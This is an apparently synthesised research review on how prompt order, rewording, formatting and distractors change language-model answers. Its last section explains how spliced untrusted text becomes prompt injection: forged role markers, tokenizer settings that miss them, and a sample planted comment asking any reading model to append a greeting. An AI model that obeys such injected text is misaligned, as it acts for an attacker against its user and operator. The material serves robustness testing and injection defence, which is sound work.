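Reordering can make a test invalid if nobody checks whether its items refer to material by position. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, tested whether models that read text and images change their answers when the material is reordered. In one set of questions about several images, they had to exclude 52 of 70 items because the question or its answer options referred to an image by its position. Shuffling the images in those items could have changed the correct answer, and a model that changed its answer to match would have looked unstable. In a second set, only 5 of 200 items had this problem.

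### An index for the order of constraints

Researchers studied the order of facts before the order of constraints. *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024) found that models were sensitive to the order of premises in a reasoning problem, even when the order made no logical difference. The SIFo benchmark, also from 2024, covers instructions, but their difficulty was ranked by hand.

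Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, measured difficulty instead. They recorded how often models met each type of constraint and treated the types with the lowest rates as the hardest. Their index then compares any order with the hardest-first order, one pair of constraints at a time:

index = (pairs in place − pairs out of place) / total number of pairs

A pair of constraints is in place if the harder one comes first. The index is 1 for the hardest-first order, −1 for the easiest-first order, and close to 0 for a thoroughly mixed order.

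Suppose A is the hardest of four constraints, followed by B, C and D, and a prompt lists them as B, A, D, C.

| Pair | Which comes first in the prompt | In place? |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | B | No |
| A and C | A | Yes |
| A and D | A | Yes |
| B and C | B | Yes |
| B and D | B | Yes |
| C and D | D | No |

Four of the six pairs are in order and two are reversed, so the index is (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. The index is based on the number of reversed pairs, which also measures the size of a reordering better than edit distance does.

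Seven constraints have 5,040 possible orders, and 573 of them have the same index, −0.05. To check whether such orders are interchangeable, Zeng and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B three times, using different orders with that index each time. The model met between 55.5% and 56.9% of the constraints. This 1.4-point spread is small, but it is almost a fifth of the difference they found between the two extreme orders.

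### Hardest first, in one turn and in several

Zeng and colleagues started with 200 seed tasks, such as writing a story, and gave each one ten different combinations of seven constraints. They arranged each combination in 12 orders, for a total of 24,000 samples. The constraints, such as a word limit, a required language or a fixed closing phrase, were independent, and a program could check them.

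Each order was tested in two ways. In the one-turn version, the model received the task and all seven constraints at once. In the multi-turn version, the user gave the task first and added the constraints over several turns, and only the final answer counted. These results are for Llama 3 8B.

| | Easiest first | Hardest first |
|---|---|---|
| One turn: constraints met | 53.3% | 61.0% |
| One turn: answers that met all seven | 1.95% | 3.5% |
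| Several turns: constraints met | 44.5% | 70.7% |
| Several turns: answers that met all seven | 0.75% | 4.0% |

In a single turn, Qwen2.5 7B had a gap of about 5 points, and the larger Llama 3 70B showed a clear benefit only with nine constraints. Over several turns, the gap was about 10 points for most models and about 25 for the two Llama 3 models. The six models in the study date from 2023 and 2024, and their low scores reflect their age. Even in the best order, Llama 3 8B almost never met all seven constraints.

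Difficulty may not explain the one-turn gain. When the hardest constraints came first, Llama 3 8B's success with required languages rose from 28.2% to 67.1%, and its success with limits on commas rose from 23.3% to 53.1%. These two groups made up only a seventh of the constraints but accounted for 64% of the net gain. The experiment may therefore show only that the model follows rules about language and commas more often when they come near the start. The difficulty ranking is also rough. It treats format constraints as harder than capitalisation constraints, although in one turn this model met the format ones far more often.

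In single-turn prompts, models also followed the two easiest groups of constraints more often when those constraints came near the start. These groups cover added content, such as a postscript, and how an answer begins or ends. Success with added content fell from 81.2% to 74.6% when those constraints moved to the end. Putting the hardest constraints first still gave better results overall, because the hard constraints gained more from coming early than the easy ones lost from coming late.

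Over several turns, success with the same two groups was far higher when they came last. It rose from 16.6% to 87.2% for added content and from 10.8% to 72.6% for beginnings and endings. A postscript is easy to write, but a model can drop it while revising its answer for a later request. Success with length limits was also higher when they came last (62.6%) than when they came first (44.1%). Most of the 25-point gap therefore probably reflects a failure to carry early constraints forward. The hardest-first order did well because it put the constraints that the model most often dropped into the final turns.

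Zeng and colleagues explain the results through attention. They estimated how strongly each constraint influenced the words of the answer and found that the total influence was greatest when the hardest constraints came first. Types of constraint with more influence also had higher success rates. These findings are consistent with their explanation, but an answer that follows a constraint will depend on its wording, so the influence could be a result of success rather than a cause.

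### What newer models do

*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 more recent models on conversations and found that they broke constraints from early turns no more often than those from recent turns. The conversations with constraints that a program could check had four to ten user turns. Even the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every constraint in only 48.4% of the tasks. The number of constraints caused most of the difficulty, since most models' success rate with three constraints was about a third of their rate with one.

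This is good evidence against forgetting in current models, but the test was easier than Zeng and colleagues' version. Each conversation had at most three constraints, and the earlier replies came from GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, so a weaker model didn't have to build on its own mistakes. The test also didn't compare hardest-first with easiest-first orders.

In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, between one and 12 constraints in a single prompt. She randomized their order so that position wouldn't distort her comparison of constraint types. The average absolute correlation between a constraint's position and whether the model followed it was 0.029, so position explains under 0.1% of the variance.

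That share makes the effect look smaller than it may be, because even a useful difference explains little of the variation in yes-or-no results. Take prompts with eight constraints, of which the models met about 41%. The standard deviation of the results is √(0.41 × 0.59) = 0.49, and the standard deviation of the position numbers 1 to 8 is 2.29. A correlation of 0.029 then gives a change per position of

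0.029 × 0.49 / 2.29 = 0.0062

This adds up to about 4 percentage points over the seven steps from first to last. The strongest correlation was −0.073, for prompts with five constraints, or about 10 points in favour of the first position. But later positions did better with three and eleven constraints, and earlier ones with five and ten, so these results don't support a general rule about where to put a constraint.

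*SCHEDBench* looks at how much a single problem changes when its constraints move. Sharma and Sharma (2026), in *SCHEDBench*, described scheduling problems in ordinary English, such as nurse rotas, timetables and factory jobs. They gave 470 of them to 13 models, once in a plain version and once with the constraints shuffled. Their measure was the number of broken constraints per assignment in the schedule, where an assignment might give one nurse one shift. For the median model, this rate typically changed by 0.045 in one direction or the other, or about one broken constraint for every 22 assignments. Five models changed by more than the noise level:

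- Llama 4 Maverick, by 0.116
- Llama 3.3 70B, by 0.091
- Claude Haiku 4.5, by 0.072
- Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, by 0.062
- GPT-5.4, by 0.041

Increases and decreases roughly cancelled out, so shuffling altered the schedules without making them much worse on average. GPT-5.5 had a median change of zero.

Sharma and Sharma estimated the noise by shuffling the constraints of 150 problems in three different ways and comparing the results, so their noise level includes the effect of changing from one random order to another. A model that exceeds it is affected more by losing the original order than by another shuffle, perhaps because the original order groups related facts together. Seven models stayed close to the noise level, but they could still be sensitive to order. To find out, a tester would need to run the unchanged prompt several times.

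Some models do better with early constraints and others with late ones. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to write marketing emails, product reviews and similar texts under as many as 20 constraints. The Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models met early constraints more often, while Mixtral, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet met late ones more often.

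The way Purpura and colleagues calculated scores makes the advantage for early constraints less certain. The score for position 1 covers lists of every length, but the score for position 20 can only come from lists with 20 constraints. Nearly all the models did worse on lists with more than 15 constraints, so late positions would score lower even if position had no effect. Late constraints still scored higher on three models, and the bias against late positions makes that result more convincing. Gemini's and Claude's scores peaked sharply at position 19 and fell sharply at position 20, but these scores come from few prompts, so the peak may not mean much.

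### Task, model generation or averaging?

Averaging can explain part of the disagreement between the early and later results. Zeng and colleagues compared the two most extreme orders. With seven constraints, each extreme is only one of 5,040 possible orders, while about three quarters of random orders have an index between −0.33 and 0.33. Across roughly that range, Llama 3 8B's one-turn score changed by only about half as much as it did between the extremes. Vasileva also pooled the results of 15 models. If some of them do better with early constraints and others with late ones, these effects partly cancel out in the average.

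Testing models only on randomly ordered input can hide large effects of order, as an experiment with data instead of constraints shows. In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave 15 models up to 2,000 short items and asked which of two labels applied to more of them. In the main test, one label applied to 1,100 items and the other to 900. Accuracy differed between the best and worst arrangements by at least 40 points for every model, and by about 90 for several. Most models did best when all the items with the majority label came first, and often fell below their random-order score when those items came in the middle or at the end.

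Chen and colleagues read 222 records of model reasoning that led to wrong answers. In 72% of them, the model mainly mentioned consecutive items from the start of the list, usually stopping within the first 200. This suggests that order matters because a model that stops early sees a fair sample of a shuffled list but a misleading sample of a sorted one. Seven constraints are much easier to read in full, so stopping early probably matters less for ordinary prompts.

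Better models are also less sensitive to order. When Paruchuri and colleagues shuffled answer options, documents and images, the rank correlation between a model's ability and its flip rate was about −0.95 across 18 models. This correlation is partly built in, because both measures are calculated from the same answers. Even the most stable model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed its answer on 13.4% of items when each was presented in six orders. Some of these changes were ordinary variation between runs. On questions about medical images, 10% of its answers changed across different orders and 3% changed when the order stayed the same. On medical questions with several text passages, the figures were 20% and 11%.

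Order can still affect newer models, however. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a gap of 40 points in the experiment with 2,000 items. The task matters too, because a model can handle a short list of formatting rules and fail on a long list that it has to read in full. For a few independent constraints and a current model, the evidence suggests an average effect of a few points at most. None of the newer studies compares hardest-first with easiest-first orders, so it is unclear how much of the change since 2025 comes from better models and how much from averaging.

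### Why jumping prompts test more than order

In *RIFT*, Jaffe, Reicin and Choi (2026) report drops in accuracy of up to 72%, far larger than those in the studies of constraints. They gave six open-weight models lists of 10 to 300 quiz questions. Each question ended with a pointer to the one to answer next. In a linear prompt, the pointers follow the order of the list. In a jumping prompt, they skip ahead by a fixed distance and wrap around at the end. With five questions and a jump of two, the correct order is 1, 3, 5, 2, 4. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers for three of the models.

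| Model | Each question alone | Linear | Jumping |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 84.8 | 55.1 | 13.9 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 80.5 | 51.9 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 75.3 | 40.0 | 2.4 |

The 72% figure is the drop from 75.3 to 2.4 in the last row, which compares single questions with a long jumping prompt. Much of that drop comes from putting many questions in one prompt. The largest difference between linear and jumping prompts was about 43 points.

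Even the 43 points reflect more than the effect of order. Changing the pointers changes the sequence in which the answers must appear, and therefore the correct output, so a jumping prompt is a different task under the definition used for harmless reordering. The model also has to find each question by its number and keep track of which ones it has answered, in lists that averaged 155 questions. The instructions told it to output only the list of answers.

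The errors fit this explanation. Depending on the model, between 33% and 60% of the wrong answers were answers to the wrong question. In linear prompts, skipping one question could make every later answer count as wrong, even if the model could answer all the questions correctly. In jumping prompts, nearly all the correct answers came within the first 20 or so questions, and models often stopped early because they wrongly treated the task as finished. RIFT is a useful test of whether a model can follow a long chain of steps, but it doesn't measure the effect of swapping two formatting rules.

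### Earlier text cannot take account of later text

One possible cause of order effects is causal attention. Most current language models compute the representation of each token in a prompt from only that token and the ones before it, so the representation of an early token can't reflect anything that comes later. The model can use the whole prompt when it starts to answer, but the early representations stay as they were.

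*Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) tested this account on 21 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions about a passage. The models averaged 69.3% when the passage came before the question and options, and 54.5% when it came after them, a drop of about 14.7 points. They scored about the same with the passage last as they did with no passage at all.

Ok and Lee first examined two other explanations for the gap. The gap was nearly the same before and after instruction training, and five worked examples raised the passage-last score by only 3.1 points, which suggests that the models weren't simply unfamiliar with the format. The models also recalled the options at least as well in the passage-last order, which suggests that they weren't forgetting them while reading the passage.

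They then compared different types of model. Encoder-only models, such as BERT, let every token use the tokens on both sides, and their average gap was only 0.02 points. Models that read the prompt this way but generate text with causal attention had a gap of 2.3 points. These models differ from the others in size and training as well, so Ok and Lee also changed the way the causal models processed the options:

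- Repeating the options after the passage raised the passage-last score by 8.2 points.
- Replacing the internal representations of the options with those from the passage-first prompt raised it by 6.0 points.
- Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap between the two orders from 14.7 points to 7.5.

In each case, the model can process the options in light of the passage, and the gap between the two orders narrows as the account predicts. Scores with step-by-step reasoning were lower in both orders, but Ok and Lee scored those answers by a different method, so only the gaps can be compared. In another test, Ok and Lee kept the passage first but blocked the models from using it when processing the options. Accuracy fell to 42.5%, well below the normal passage-last score of 54.5%. The block lowered accuracy more than reordering does, perhaps because the models had never worked under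 such a restriction, so this test is weaker evidence for the account.

The gap was 6 to 7 points for short passages and 21 to 25 points for longer ones. Step-by-step reasoning removed 83% of the gap on a larger Gemini model.

Causal attention explains less about independent constraints. "Use the 24-hour clock" means the same thing whether or not the model has already read "Answer in one sentence", and both come before the first word of the answer. The account also doesn't predict that hard constraints should come first. It applies better to constraints that depend on one another. If a prompt gives a rule and then an exception, the model first processes the rule as though it had no exception, and has to combine the two later. Putting the exception before the rule, in the same sentence, should avoid this. Ok and Lee didn't test it, because they moved only passages.

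## Which operators disturb models most when the changes are equally large?

When edits are about the same size, rewording a prompt seems to change more answers than reordering it, reformatting it or adding a harmless sentence. The largest study to match edits by size found a difference of almost 20 percentage points, but this difference nearly disappears in some of the study's checks. The study also left out hard negatives. In most studies that don't match edits by size, hard negatives lower accuracy far more than paraphrases do.

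### Two reasons raw comparisons mislead

Operators differ in how much text they change. In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo (2026) found that their average paraphrase had six times the edit distance of their average formatting change. If the paraphrases flip more answers, it may be only because they change more text, since flip rate tends to rise with the share of tokens changed.

Models also give different answers to identical prompts. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave three models 150 tasks that required calling the right software function with the right arguments. They ran each task ten times at temperature zero, and 0.7% to 2.7% of tasks had varying results. They then tried four harmless changes, such as collapsing spaces or putting a label around the request.

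The audit reports that these changes caused 11 to 58 times as much variation as rerunning the tasks. That ratio is misleading because it compares variation in single tasks with variation in whole-test averages, and averaging over 150 tasks removes most of the variation. The audit's appendix also gives the rerun variation for single tasks, which allows a fairer comparison. When results are either right or wrong, the squared standard deviation of the difference is almost exactly the share of tasks whose result changed.

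| Model | Results that changed between identical runs | Results that changed between two wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.2% | 3.4% |

On this measure, wording had a clear effect on two of the models and no visible effect on Llama 3.3 70B.

Agents that do longer tasks vary much more. *WatchPoint* (2026) compared two equivalent runs of a coding agent at temperature zero and found that 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) switched between pass and fail. A flip rate of 12% on those tasks would therefore be almost no evidence that the operator had an effect. Small effects also take many runs to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation that coding agents need about 9 runs to detect a 2-point improvement and about 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. Halving the difference quadruples the runs needed because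 the uncertainty of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs.

One remedy is to measure the noise and subtract it. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) did this in *JudgeSense* for 25 models that grade text. They compared how often each model agreed with itself when the grading instructions stayed the same and when the wording changed. Rewording lowered agreement by 18 percentage points when models rated the coherence of summaries on a five-point scale, and by 3 to 6 points on three tasks with only two possible verdicts. Much of that difference comes from the scale, because the drop for coherence was only 7 points when they merged the five ratings into two.

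Subtracting a model's agreement with itself under reworded instructions from its agreement under identical ones can make a noisy model look stable, because it has less agreement to lose. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same coherence rating 99.8% of the time when the instructions were identical and 79.2% when they were reworded, a loss of 20.6 points. Inside an agent harness (the software that runs a model as an agent), the figures were 68.4% and 56.0%, so the loss fell to 12.4 points even though the model was less consistent in both conditions. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions from results where a model agrees with itself less than 90% of the time.

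### Comparing an edit with a paraphrase of the same size

Yang and colleagues designed their method to find out whether a model reacts to a particular fact, such as a patient's gender, or merely to the fact that the text changed. It has five steps:

1. Make the targeted edit, for example by swapping "he" and "she" throughout, and measure the share of tokens it changes.
2. Ask a language model for a harmless paraphrase of the original that changes the same share of tokens, within 0.5 percentage points. Tell it how far off each attempt was, and allow up to 50 attempts. If none is close enough, keep the closest one that doesn't exceed the target.
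3. Run the tested model on the original, the targeted edit and the paraphrase.
4. Measure how far the targeted edit moved the output from the original, and how far the paraphrase did. Subtract the second distance from the first.
5. Test whether the average difference is larger than chance would explain.

They first applied this to 919 medical exam questions on which the patient's gender should make no difference. Changing the gender flipped 14.9% of the answers from an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Paraphrases of the same size flipped 14.1%, a difference of about seven questions, which chance could easily produce (*p* = 0.27), so the 14.9% is not strong evidence of gender bias by itself. A 70-billion-parameter version was steadier, with 7.4% of answers flipped by gender edits and 6.0% by paraphrases, and the gender edits did have a small additional effect (*p* = 0.04).

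Yang and colleagues then repeated part of an earlier study, MedPerturb, which had concluded that models were sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. It used 100 patient descriptions and asked three yes-or-no questions about each, such as whether the patient could manage at home. The edits swapped the gender, removed it, made the patient sound uncertain, or made the language more colourful. With two Llama 3.1 models and five measures of change, this gave 120 tests. To limit false alarms from so many tests, they lowered the significance threshold from the usual 5% to about 0.4% within each group of twelve.

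Only five of the 120 tests found a significant effect. All five were for colourful language on the smaller model, and they covered two of the three questions, so they are closer to two findings than five. Neither gender edit had a significant effect.

The matching worked much better for small edits than for large ones. When the target was at most 5% of the tokens, 153 of 157 paraphrases came within the tolerance. When it was above 20%, only 43 of 196 did, and the rest fell short by an average of 27 percentage points. The shortfall makes the colourful-language result slightly less convincing, because some of its paraphrases changed less text than the edits they were compared with. It also strengthens the finding that uncertain language had no significant effect, because those edits had more chance to show one than the paraphrases did.

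Yang and colleagues would have reached a different conclusion if they had compared the edits only with noise. They also asked the models each unchanged question ten times, and compared the variation in those answers with the effect of each edit. The effect exceeded this noise in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but in 12 of those 14 it didn't exceed the effect of a paraphrase. The two tests use different statistics, so the change of test may explain some of the drop from 14 to 2.

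### What flip rate misses

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 before an edit and 0.85 afterwards. Its answer is still "yes", so the flip rate is zero even though the model has become three times as likely to say "no". Yang and colleagues detect such shifts with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the full probability distributions before and after the edit.

It builds on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities *P* is from another set *Q*, summing over the answer options *k*:

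KL(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*k*) log₂ [*P*(*k*) / *Q*(*k*)]

This gives a different result if *P* and *Q* trade places, and it has no upper limit. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each set with their average, *M*:

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P*‖*M*) + ½ KL(*Q*‖*M*)

It is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when they have no option in common. In the example, *P* is (0.95, 0.05), *Q* is (0.85, 0.15) and *M* is (0.90, 0.10):

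- KL(*P*‖*M*) = 0.95 × log₂(0.95/0.90) + 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.10) = 0.024
- KL(*Q*‖*M*) = 0.85 × log₂(0.85/0.90) + 0.15 × log₂(0.15/0.10) = 0.018
- JSD = (0.024 + 0.018) / 2 = 0.021

If the probability of "yes" instead falls from 0.55 to 0.45, the shift is again ten points, but the answer flips. The divergence is only 0.007, a third of the previous figure, because it gives a ten-point shift less weight when the model was already undecided. Flip rate therefore counts this shift but not the previous one, which had the larger divergence.

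In simulations, the divergence detected moderate effects that flip rate nearly always missed. Its main drawback is that it needs the probabilities of the answer options. Many commercial services don't provide these, and they aren't meaningful for open-ended writing.

Yang and colleagues used 4,472 short biographies to check that their method can find a real bias. They asked Qwen3-32B whether each person was a professor or a nurse, then swapped the gendered words. The swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a matched paraphrase did, but both this difference and the divergence were statistically significant. Making a biography female consistently lowered the log-odds of "professor" (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "nurse") by about 0.49. If the two answers were equally likely, that would lower the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%. For most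 of the biographies, one answer was much more likely than the other, with log-odds that varied by 15 to 20, so the shift rarely changed the answer.

The extra flips were about as common among the biographies (0.7 points) as among the medical questions on the smaller model (0.8 points), but only the biography result was significant. There were almost five times as many biographies, and their background flip rate was probably much lower. The 919 medical questions were too few to separate a small gender effect from the smaller model's general sensitivity to wording, so the medical result doesn't rule out such an effect.

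### Five operators at matched sizes

Zhang and Guo compared five operators, using each to make one variant of every question. They tested ten models on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and questions that require combining documents (HotpotQA). Each model worked both by reasoning step by step and as an agent that alternates between reasoning and actions, which makes 60 combinations. Eight more combinations used a different model to write the edits. The distances below are normalised edit distances, counted in characters.

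| Operator | How they made the change | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | A small Qwen model rewrites the question | 0.480 |
| Synonyms | The same model replaces two or three common verbs or adjectives | 0.257 |
| Reordering | A program moves sentences or clauses but not the question itself | 0.284 |
| Formatting | A program puts statements on separate lines or in bullet points | 0.078 |
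| Distractor | A program adds a plainly irrelevant sentence from a fixed list | 0.485 |

They group paraphrases and synonyms as rewording, and the other three operators as changes of presentation. They report a flip rate, which they call the inconsistency rate. To match the size of the changes, they sort each combination's variants into ten bins by edit distance and keep equal numbers from the two groups in each bin. For example, if a bin held eight reworded variants and five changes of presentation, they would keep five of each.

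After matching, the inconsistency rate averaged 19.69 percentage points higher for rewording, compared with 18.90 points before matching, and rewording had the higher rate in 64 of the 68 combinations. Measuring size by shared tokens, embeddings or length instead gave gaps of 18.9 to 20.9 points. However, the median gap fell from 18.75 to 15.50 points after matching, so a few very large gaps pulled up the average.

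Even after matching, the two groups differ in how much of the original question they leave intact. A distractor with a distance of 0.48 adds a sentence and leaves the question unchanged, while a paraphrase with the same distance may rewrite nearly all of it. The result may partly reflect this difference, and matching on any single measure of edit size would not remove it.

Zhang and Guo don't report how often the models changed their answers when the prompt stayed the same. This matters less for the gap between the two groups than for each group's rate, because noise should raise both rates by similar amounts.

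Bad paraphrases are a bigger concern. A 3-billion-parameter model reworded the questions and a 7-billion-parameter model checked that they still had the same answer, while the presentation changes followed fixed rules. If some reworded questions changed meaning despite the check, the agents would be right to answer them differently, but the scoring would count this as inconsistency. Almost all of these errors would be in the rewording group.

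### How well the 20-point gap holds up

The paper's own checks make the size of the gap very uncertain. Without the Qwen models, the average over the remaining 48 combinations falls to 11.10 points. The 20 Qwen combinations must therefore have averaged

(68 × 19.69 − 48 × 11.10) / 20 ≈ 40 points

Qwen models also wrote and checked most of the reworded questions, and the choice of writer seems to matter. Across eight combinations, the gaps measured with two Qwen writers correlated at 0.79, but those measured with one of those writers and MiMo, a model from another family, correlated at only 0.34. This doesn't prove that the choice of writer caused the larger gap.

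Zhang and Guo also tested their explanation on a new model, Qwen2.5 14B. They had predicted that the gap would appear when a capable model works on tasks it can handle. In the four combinations that fit this description, the gap averaged 1.08 points and was positive in three. Zhang and Guo emphasise that the average stays at 10.0 points when these four are pooled with twelve earlier combinations, but nearly all of that average comes from the earlier ones. The four new results alone agree with the predicted direction but provide almost no support for a large effect.

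The table for this test also conflicts with the main result. It lists 28 of the original combinations, and the gap is positive in only 14. If these 28 belong to the 68 in the main analysis and Zhang and Guo calculated the gap in the same way, at most 54 of the 68 could be positive, but they report 64. They don't explain the discrepancy.

A second judge's verdicts weaken the result further. MiMo reassessed 1,486 of the Qwen judge's decisions. Cohen's kappa between the two judges was 0.50, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With MiMo's verdicts, the gap was positive in 20 of 36 combinations, compared with 18 expected by chance. Each combination's result is noisy because MiMo reassessed only a sample of the decisions, but an effect of 20 points should have been easier to see.

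AgentDiff is moderate evidence that rewording changes more answers than harmless changes of presentation do. The true gap could be from about one point to more than ten, depending on the model and the quality of the paraphrases.

Zhang and Guo also compared agents' steps in 1,800 runs of Qwen2.5 14B. Rewording and changes of presentation affected the first step about equally. From the second step on, rewording moved the agent's written reasoning further from the original than changes of presentation did, with similarity scores 5.6 points lower at step two and about 9 points lower at steps three and four. Zhang and Guo call this "stealth divergence" and warn that someone who monitors only an agent's final action can miss it.

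Most of this drift can't have changed the outcome, since the same model's final answers showed a gap of about one point. Some of it may be repeated vocabulary, since an agent that reads "purchased" instead of "bought" will probably write "purchased" in its reasoning, which lowers a word-based similarity score without changing the logic. Among the original ten models, rewording led to longer-lasting differences on GSM8K but had no clear effect of this kind on the other two benchmarks.

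### Why other studies rank the operators differently

In other studies, misleading text seems to disturb models much more than paraphrasing does. Romanou and colleagues found that paraphrasing lowered accuracy by less than a point for most of their models, while Lee and colleagues found very large losses with hard negatives. In *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026) compared several operators on the same seven models. Only a contrastive addition, which sets the problem beside a different scenario or a common misconception, lowered every model's average score. The average drop ranged from 0.09 to 0.45 on a scale where a perfect match with the reference solution scores 1. Paraphrase had much milder effects on the more robust models.

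That study used only 19 problems, ran each version once and didn't match the sizes of the edits. It also scored solutions by their embedding similarity to a reference, so a correct solution may score lower because it is worded differently. The contrastive additions can change the meaning of the problem, as de Zarzà and colleagues acknowledge. Still, the ranking agrees with the larger studies of hard negatives.

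These findings are compatible with AgentDiff because a model can change many answers while losing little accuracy. Suppose a paraphrase turns 10% of a model's answers from right to wrong and 9% from wrong to right. The flip rate is 19%, but accuracy falls by only one point. If a hard negative turns 10% from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right, the flip rate is only 11%, but accuracy falls by nine points. Ranking the two operators by flip rate therefore gives the opposite order from ranking them by lost accuracy. The tool-calling audit found a mild case of such offsetting changes in Gemini 3.5 Flash, which passed different tasks under the four wordings while its accuracy stayed between 80% and 82%.

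The studies also use different distractors. AgentDiff's is a single, obviously irrelevant sentence, while a hard negative offers a rival answer. Yang and colleagues included a harmless sentence, "A family member came with me to the appointment," as a second baseline, which allows a rough comparison with paraphrase. Paraphrases matched to the small gender edits flipped about as many answers as this sentence did, within two percentage points. Paraphrases matched to the larger style edits flipped up to 12 points more than the sentence. This fits AgentDiff's ranking, but those paraphrases usually changed far more tokens than the added sentence did.

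It may be unfair to compare hard negatives with other edits of the same size, because their harm depends so little on length. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) varied the share of hard negatives among the documents given to a model and filled the rest with easy or random distractors. Much of the total loss in accuracy came with the first 10% of hard negatives. One convincing rival passage may therefore do more damage than many harmless ones of the same length.

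Edit size predicts difficulty imperfectly in other tests too. *VeRA* (2026) altered the numbers and wording of problems from two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition. The changes were similar in size in both years, averaging 0.28 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet accuracy dropped twice as much on the 2024 problems as on the 2025 ones. Models may have seen more of the 2024 problems in training and so lost more when the details changed.

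A better control for hard negatives is harmless text of the same length in the same place. Luo and colleagues used a similar design with their random documents.

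## How does splicing untrusted text into the context become prompt injection?

Splicing becomes prompt injection when an attacker writes the inserted text and the model follows it as an instruction, against the wishes of the user or operator. With harmless content, the same insertion is a distractor test. A tester can therefore measure the effect of an instruction by changing only the inserted text.

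### The settings of a splice

A splice has four settings, shown here for the reader's comment in the Mill Lane notice.

| Setting | Choices | Mill Lane example |
|---|---|---|
| Source channel | Web page, email, retrieved document, tool output | The attached notice |
| Position | Before, after, inside or in place of the existing text | After the last sentence |
| Length | Number of tokens | 12 words |
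| Content | A fact, a question, a request | A request to residents |

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) tests models that score texts, such as search rankers, by splicing in harmless text. The researchers inserted random sentences from Wikipedia and a web collection at the start, middle or end of a relevant passage. Each sentence had to have at least five words, including a noun and a verb. Any rise in the passage's score counted as a failure, since an unrelated sentence can't make a passage more relevant.

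Replacing the old text with the new also removes information. If the comment replaced the whole water notice, the model couldn't give the hours even if it ignored the comment. Replacement therefore suits tests that only check whether the model follows the inserted instructions. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses it this way, replacing a tool's normal output with an injection and checking whether the agent calls the tool that the attacker named.

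### Why role markers don't enforce authority

An application joins the system prompt, the user's message and any data into one list of tokens, with markers that show each part's role, such as system, user or tool. The markers are themselves tokens, and they affect the output only because the model learned to respond to them in training. They can't enforce permissions the way an operating system does when it refuses to run a file.

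Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how well models keep track of these roles. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers for five roles and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise the role from the model's hidden states. Because the passages were the same for every role, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. They then put the users' messages from 200 real conversations inside tool markers. If the markers determined the role, the probe should have classified nearly all of this text as tool output. On four open models, it gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that the text came from the user, and at most 20% that it came from a tool.

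A probe shows what information the hidden states contain, but doesn't prove that the model acts on it. However, across 1,000 injection attempts with the same command in different framings, agents followed the command far more often when the probe classified it as the user's.

Models still give markers some authority, and an attacker can type a marker's characters into a web page. Depending on the application's tokenizer, the model receives either the real marker token or ordinary tokens that spell the same characters. Zhan and colleagues compared the two versions. Because spelling out a marker adds tokens, they split some ordinary words in the real-marker version into more tokens to make the lengths equal. On three of four open model families, injections succeeded 39 to 66 percentage points less often when the markers arrived as ordinary tokens. On Qwen3-8B, the difference was only 8 points,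 because the model recognised the spelled-out marker from its text while reasoning.

These results seem to conflict with Ye and colleagues' finding that style outweighs markers, but the two groups tested different things. Ye and colleagues used genuine tool markers, which should lower the authority of the text inside them, while Zhan and colleagues used forged markers meant to raise it. Markers may be better at raising authority than at lowering it. The studies also used different models, with only the Qwen family in common.

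Many tokenizers have an option to treat markers in incoming text as ordinary characters. But Zhan and colleagues found that this option missed the markers for tool output in 33 of 67 tokenizer configurations, which cover 255 of the 400 most downloaded chat models on Hugging Face.

### From an irrelevant fact to an instruction

A tester can find where a distractor becomes an injection by changing only the content and keeping the channel, position and length fixed. Each comment in this series has 12 words, but a real test would match the number of tokens.

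| Comment added to the notice | What it does | What a failure would look like |
|---|---|---|
| "The village hall was painted green last spring by a local firm." | States an irrelevant fact | The model gives the wrong hours |
| "Does anyone know when the library van will next visit the village?" | Asks an unrelated question | The model tries to answer it |
| "Please bring your own bottles to the hall, and tell your neighbours." | Asks residents to do something | The model presents this as the water company's advice |
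| A request that any language model reading the page end its answer with a particular greeting | Instructs the model | The answer ends with the greeting |

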